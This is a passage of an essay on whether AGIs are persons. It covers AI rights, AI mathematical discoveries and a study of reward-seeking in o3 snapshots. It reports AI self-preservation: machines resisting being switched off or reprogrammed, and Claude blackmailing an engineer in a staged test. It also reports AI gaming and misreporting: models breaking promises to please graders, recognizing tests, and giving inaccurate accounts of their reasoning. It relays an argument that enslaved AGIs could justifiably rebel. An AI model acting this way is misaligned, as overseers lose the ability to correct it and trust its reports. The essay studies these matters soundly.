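Deutsch told Cowen that his main worry about AGIs is that people will enslave them. He imagined programmers adding code to detect and extinguish dangerous thoughts, such as how many paperclips the AGI could make today. The AGI would become far less creative, but its remaining creativity would be as dangerous as before, and it would now have "a legitimate moral justification for rebelling". Slaves often rebel, and enslaved AGIs might be stronger than their masters.

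Chipkin would raise AGIs as we raise children, by explaining things to them and letting them disagree. He believes there is only one kind of people, so AGIs should have the same rights as everyone else, however clever they are, just as Einstein didn't get extra votes for his intelligence. Others have come to worry about slavery through different reasoning. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Controlling Tools or Aligning Creatures?*, Emmett Shear of the AI company Softmax and Séb Krier of Google DeepMind discuss how today's methods of control could drift towards slavery if AIs turn out to have values of their own.

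If an AGI is a person in the moral sense, the charge is very serious. It is less convincing as advice about safety. Raising children works partly because they are born with empathy and a wish for approval, and partly because they stay small and weak for years while they learn. An AGI that thought a thousand times faster than we do would get through eighteen years of growing up in less than a week, leaving the people raising it little time to guide it.

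Cowen then asked whether it would be acceptable for AGIs to be no more enslaved to their preferences than nature has made us. Deutsch said yes, adding that he doesn't think nature has enslaved us. This is a significant concession because it seems to allow designers to give an AGI a good initial character, including something like empathy, as long as it can later change its mind. Eli wants something similar, and insists that alignment, the attempt to give AI good goals, doesn't mean locking in our current values. But Deutsch thinks a person can overcome almost any starting point, while Eli thinks a bad one could make a good outcome impossible.

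### Rights for machines with the wrong goals

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein also want AGIs to have rights, but they expect AGIs to have goals that humans don't share. Their paper, *AI Rights for Human Safety*, defines AGI by what it can do and explicitly leaves out consciousness and personhood. They worry about what happens when a company owns a machine whose goals overlap with the company's by 40%, and the company could replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. The company will want to switch the machine off or reprogram it, and the machine will want to prevent this.

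They model this as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each side gets 3 if both keep the peace and 1 if both attack, while a lone attacker gets 4 and its victim gets 0. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does. So both attack and get 1, although both could have had 3.

Salib and Goldstein argue that a right not to be switched off wouldn't solve the problem, because humans couldn't credibly promise to respect it as the machines grew more powerful. A peace treaty wouldn't work either, since a breach might leave no survivors to sue. They propose giving AGIs the rights that corporations already have to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AGI could then sell people a cancer cure in return for computing power, and each side would have a reason to preserve the other so that they could keep trading. An AGI with property would also have something to lose, so courts could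 punish it for fraud or violence.

Whether this keeps the peace depends on how much the trade is worth. Say it brings the AGI 5 a year, while a successful attack would bring 100 once and end the trade. If the trade has a 90% chance of continuing each year, it is worth 5/(1 − 0.9), or 50, and the AGI attacks. If the chance is 98%, the trade is worth 250 and the AGI keeps the peace. Salib and Goldstein argue that humans would have something to sell for a long time, even to machines that were better at everything, because the machines' time would be too valuable to spend on lesser tasks. This is the principle of comparative advantage, but it only shows that trading with us is better for the machines than ignoring us. They might gain even more by taking our land and electricity to run more machines.

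The paperclip machine could sign these contracts, and it would keep them as long as they served its goal. Deutsch hopes for an AGI that keeps its promises because it understands why promises matter, and he would give it every right that humans have. Salib and Goldstein think political rights are probably unnecessary, which avoids the problem of a voter that can make a million copies of itself before an election.

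## Whether today's AI systems fit the division between tools and persons

Deutsch wouldn't extend the rights of persons to a chatbot. He distinguishes tools, which carry out what people ask and create no explanations, from persons, who create explanations and decide for themselves what to do. Chipkin's argument depends on every machine being one or the other. If that's true, we can reason with any machine that is better than us at inventing things, and any machine we can't reason with will be too limited to threaten us by itself.

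Chipkin doesn't seem to have made this distinction in print, but a friend of Chipkin's did in a 2025 Effective Altruism Forum post about giving up a decade-long fear of AI. The friend thinks language models remix their training data and never originate a theory, because they have no curiosity and choose no problems of their own. The post compares expecting a mind to appear in a bigger model to the old belief that meat turns into maggots. Its writer expects AI to go on automating narrow tasks until somebody understands how people create explanations and can program a computer to do the same.

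### Altman's test

In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman more or less agreed. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither of them gave a definition or a test, and that researchers have no generally accepted one. Astra did very well on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose aims players must work out without instructions. It scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one that preserved its reasoning between requests. Deutsch could accept these scores without changing his view, because working out what a game's designer wants is different from deciding whether the game is worth playing.

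Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a hypothetical test in which a future GPT-8 solves quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling quantum theory with Einstein's theory of gravity, and can explain why it picked that problem and how it solved it. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch said this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence. He thinks we know that people are general intelligences "by telling their story", and that human thinking is primarily about choosing motivations rather than turning prompts into output.

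It is to Deutsch's credit that he named something that would change his mind, and part of it may not be far off. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists a "candidate framework for quantizing gravity" among the things that AI systems helped to produce in ten days of November 2026. A candidate isn't a solution. But the article also notes that human researchers still set the agenda, and this is where current systems would fail Altman's test even if the physics were right. If somebody told a model to work on quantum gravity, the honest answer to "why did you pick this problem?" is that it didn't. (Plenty of doctoral students would have to say the same about their supervisors, though they could have quit.)

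Asking for a story is a problem because language models are very good at producing them. A model trained on more scientists' memoirs than any human has read could easily write a touching account of its long fascination with gravity. One of Deep Dish's readers mentioned research in which Claude, Anthropic's model, did some arithmetic by an unusual internal method, then described the schoolbook method when explaining its work. People also misreport their own reasons, so this doesn't invalidate the test, but the evidence should include a record of what the system did along the way, not only its later account.

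### A faster way to solve 3-SAT

For creativity, there is now a lot of evidence of this kind. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any guest list satisfies every one of a set of conditions, each of the form "Ann comes to dinner, or Bob comes, or Carol stays at home". With *n* guests there are 2ⁿ possible lists, which for 100 guests is about a million trillion trillion. Computer scientists had found methods much better than trying every list, but the time these took still grew exponentially. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that the time needed would always grow exponentially in the worst case. Cook (2026) describes it for logical formulas in general in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*.

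Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes it. The notation in the title means that the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*. For example, an exponent of √*n* only doubles when the number of guests quadruples. The algorithm also counts the solutions, which is harder than deciding whether one exists. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on October 16 with no human input, writing 14 million tokens, or roughly a hundred novels, in the process. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation, and the proof also exists in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

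The proof is certainly new, since no text in the training data contained it. It also gives an explanation, because proving that the algorithm works gives a reason why nobody has to search through so many possibilities. It looks a lot like progress as Popper described it, since it showed that a bold conjecture many experts relied on was false. The paper cites several works on the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system that people who study 3-SAT rarely need, and if drawing on existing work in this way is remixing, then most human mathematics is remixing too.

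One could object that a proof may establish a fact without explaining it. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston, who thought the product of mathematics was clarity and understanding, "not theorems, by themselves". The website hosting the 3-SAT paper lists the degree of human understanding of the paper as "some parts". But this rating seems to describe only the readers. A proof can contain an explanation that nobody has understood yet, and Deutsch, who thinks people can learn anything, should expect us to understand it eventually.

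A better reply for Deutsch's side is that mathematics suits machines unusually well. The physicist Adam Frank calls the recent results an achievement, "full stop". But in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* (Frank, 2026), he stresses that humans gave the AIs both the problems and the history of earlier work on them. Rich of Deep Dish made a related point before any of these results, about AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at Go by playing itself. A game of Go has a clear winner, and almost nothing in real life does. Mathematics has a similarly clear test, because Lean can check whether a proof is correct. If a machine gets its problem from a person and its criticism from a proof checker, it might need very little of what Deutsch means by creativity.

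However, Lean can only check an argument that somebody has written out. It can't tell a mathematician which of several half-formed ideas deserves another week. Another of Anthropic's searches shows how much of this the models now do for themselves. As Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) relates, a member of staff asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about where a function closely tied to the prime numbers equals zero. The employee, Jarred Sumner, isn't a mathematician and left the mathematical choices to the model. Claude tried 650 ideas and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which wrote hundreds of programs and ran thousands of checks against known zeros. It still didn't prove the hypothesis, but it improved a longstanding result on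 what fraction of the zeros must obey it. (The full proof came in November, also with AI.)

This is conjecture and criticism by any ordinary description, and the success came on a slightly different problem from the one Sumner had set. Deutsch's side can point out that Claude stopped after the 650 failures and a human had to tell it to go on. Andrew Wiles, by contrast, worked on Fermat's last theorem for seven years, mostly in secret, because he badly wanted to know the answer. This difference is limited evidence, though, since a programmer could replace Sumner's second prompt with a line of code.

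Some people ask for more than persistence. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) reports a colleague's view that AI can't be truly creative because it has never posed a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström considers this a frantic moving of the goalposts. That criticism isn't quite fair to Deutsch, who made the choice of problems central to his answer to Altman. But the colleague's standard would exclude nearly every human who has ever lived. Deutsch counts people who can't read a form as universal explainers, so he can't infer from a lack of great questions that a machine isn't one.

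Chipkin also can't infer from an AI system's great answers that it is a person. His theory is about what goes on inside a mind, and nobody knows what to look for there. His friends sometimes write as if this ignorance were reassuring, because we can't program what we don't understand. But evolution produced universal explainers without anyone understanding how they work, and one of Deep Dish's readers suggested that enough reinforcement learning, meaning training by trial and reward, could do the same. Ben Chugg, co-host of the podcast *Increments*, replied to such arguments that although a large enough neural network can approximate any function, this guarantees only that a suitable network exists, not that training will find it. Chugg is right, but a result about which networks exist also can't show that training won't find one.

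### Working for the grader

According to Chipkin's argument, these systems shouldn't have aims of their own, whatever we call them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, an automated grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developers want a model that does the task, but they might end up with one that tries to get a high score. They couldn't tell by watching it, because both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

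In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated them by changing what the model believes about the grader. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. They used training instead of a prompt because the model might not believe information in a prompt, or might realize it was being tested. Then they gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking an explicit promise it had made to a supervisor.

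The models were snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. An early snapshot broke its promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 24% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late snapshot the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The researchers also used trivial preferences, such as whether to write double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding tests, later snapshots tended to side more with the grader against users or developers, though the strength of this trend varied between tests. There was much less change when the conflict was between authorities other than the grader. Training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 points to 86.

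In the optimizer's formula, the documents changed the probabilities but not U. The late snapshot behaved as if it valued a high score, and it kept or broke its promise accordingly. Nobody at OpenAI had decided that it should value this. This supports the worry about alien goals, since it shows that training can produce an aim that the designers didn't intend and that sometimes overrides the ones they did.

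This behaviour is still very different from the paperclip machine's. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model may do in one setting but not another, for instance when writing code but not in ordinary chat. They can't determine with their method whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. The tendency also changed a great deal during training, so it was hardly fixed. Testing Deutsch's theory would require giving the models good reasons to stop seeking the grader's approval, which the experiment didn't do. Deutsch could also say that o3 isn't a person, so its behaviour is no evidence about whether a person could hold on to such a goal.

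He would be right about that, but the results are awkward for his category of tools, because a tool is supposed to do what people want. His defenders could answer that the snapshot was perfectly obedient and that its developers had, in effect, put the grader in charge. But in this sense every machine, including the paperclip machine, would be obedient, because it does whatever its construction makes it do.

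### Inventive, dangerous and not a person

The Claude model that solved 3-SAT and the o3 snapshots that broke their promises are different systems from different companies, but it is hard to see what would stop one system from having both traits. It could be inventive enough to find a new way into a bank's computers and devoted enough to some score to use it, yet be unable to question whether the score mattered. Ali Afroz, a Deep Dish reader, argued that if an AI acts like a superintelligent agent, it makes no difference whether its goals are really its own.

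Rich argued that language models lack what an agent needs, including a standing reward signal, a state that persists and some way of acting on the world. Rich also noted that copies of Claude end billions of times a day without objecting, and that when Claude blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown, it was playing along with a scene the researchers had set up. This is a sensible correction to some of the more sensational headlines. But the o3 snapshots broke their promises out of habits from earlier training, even though their answers no longer earned any reward. Claude's subagents worked on one problem for a day and a half, which is long enough to empty someone's account. And a model that is only playing a blackmailer can still send a real threat if it has access to someone's email.

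Rich also expected reinforcement learning to produce "spiky" abilities, excellent where success is easy to check and poor elsewhere. This is plausible but not very comforting, because success is easy to check for some of the worst things a machine could do, such as breaking into a computer. Another reader, Sonnie Bailey, worried most about AI making it easier to engineer a dangerous pathogen, which would require no intent or creativity from the AI.

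The remaining reply is that all of this is ordinary safety work. Rich calls the faults of current models "mundane alignment problems", agrees that they are important and is glad that people are working on them. On this view, a model that cheats is a malfunctioning tool, and one that helps a terrorist is a tool in the wrong hands, as many other technologies have been. The reply has some merit. If today's systems are tools, nobody wrongs them by reading their thoughts, restricting them or switching them off, and Deutsch's objection to enslaving AGIs doesn't apply. Anyone who accepts his division between tools and persons should be happy with strict controls on current AI.

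Engineers make ordinary machines safe mainly by testing them, and a bridge behaves the same whether or not it is being inspected. Volkswagen's diesel cars were an exception. Their software cut emissions during official tests, and regulators took years to catch it. People wrote that cheating into the software, but a reward-seeking model can learn to cheat on tests without anyone intending it. Højmark and colleagues give hand-picked examples in which a model recognizes a test of its loyalties and sides with the user because it expects graders to reward that. They also doubt that more varied training would remove the habit, since a model that correctly guesses what the grader wants scores as high as one with good intentions.

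The same habit would make Altman's test unreliable. A model that had learned to produce answers its graders liked, and that identified Deutsch as a grader, would have an incentive to tell him it had always been curious about quantum gravity, whether or not that was true.
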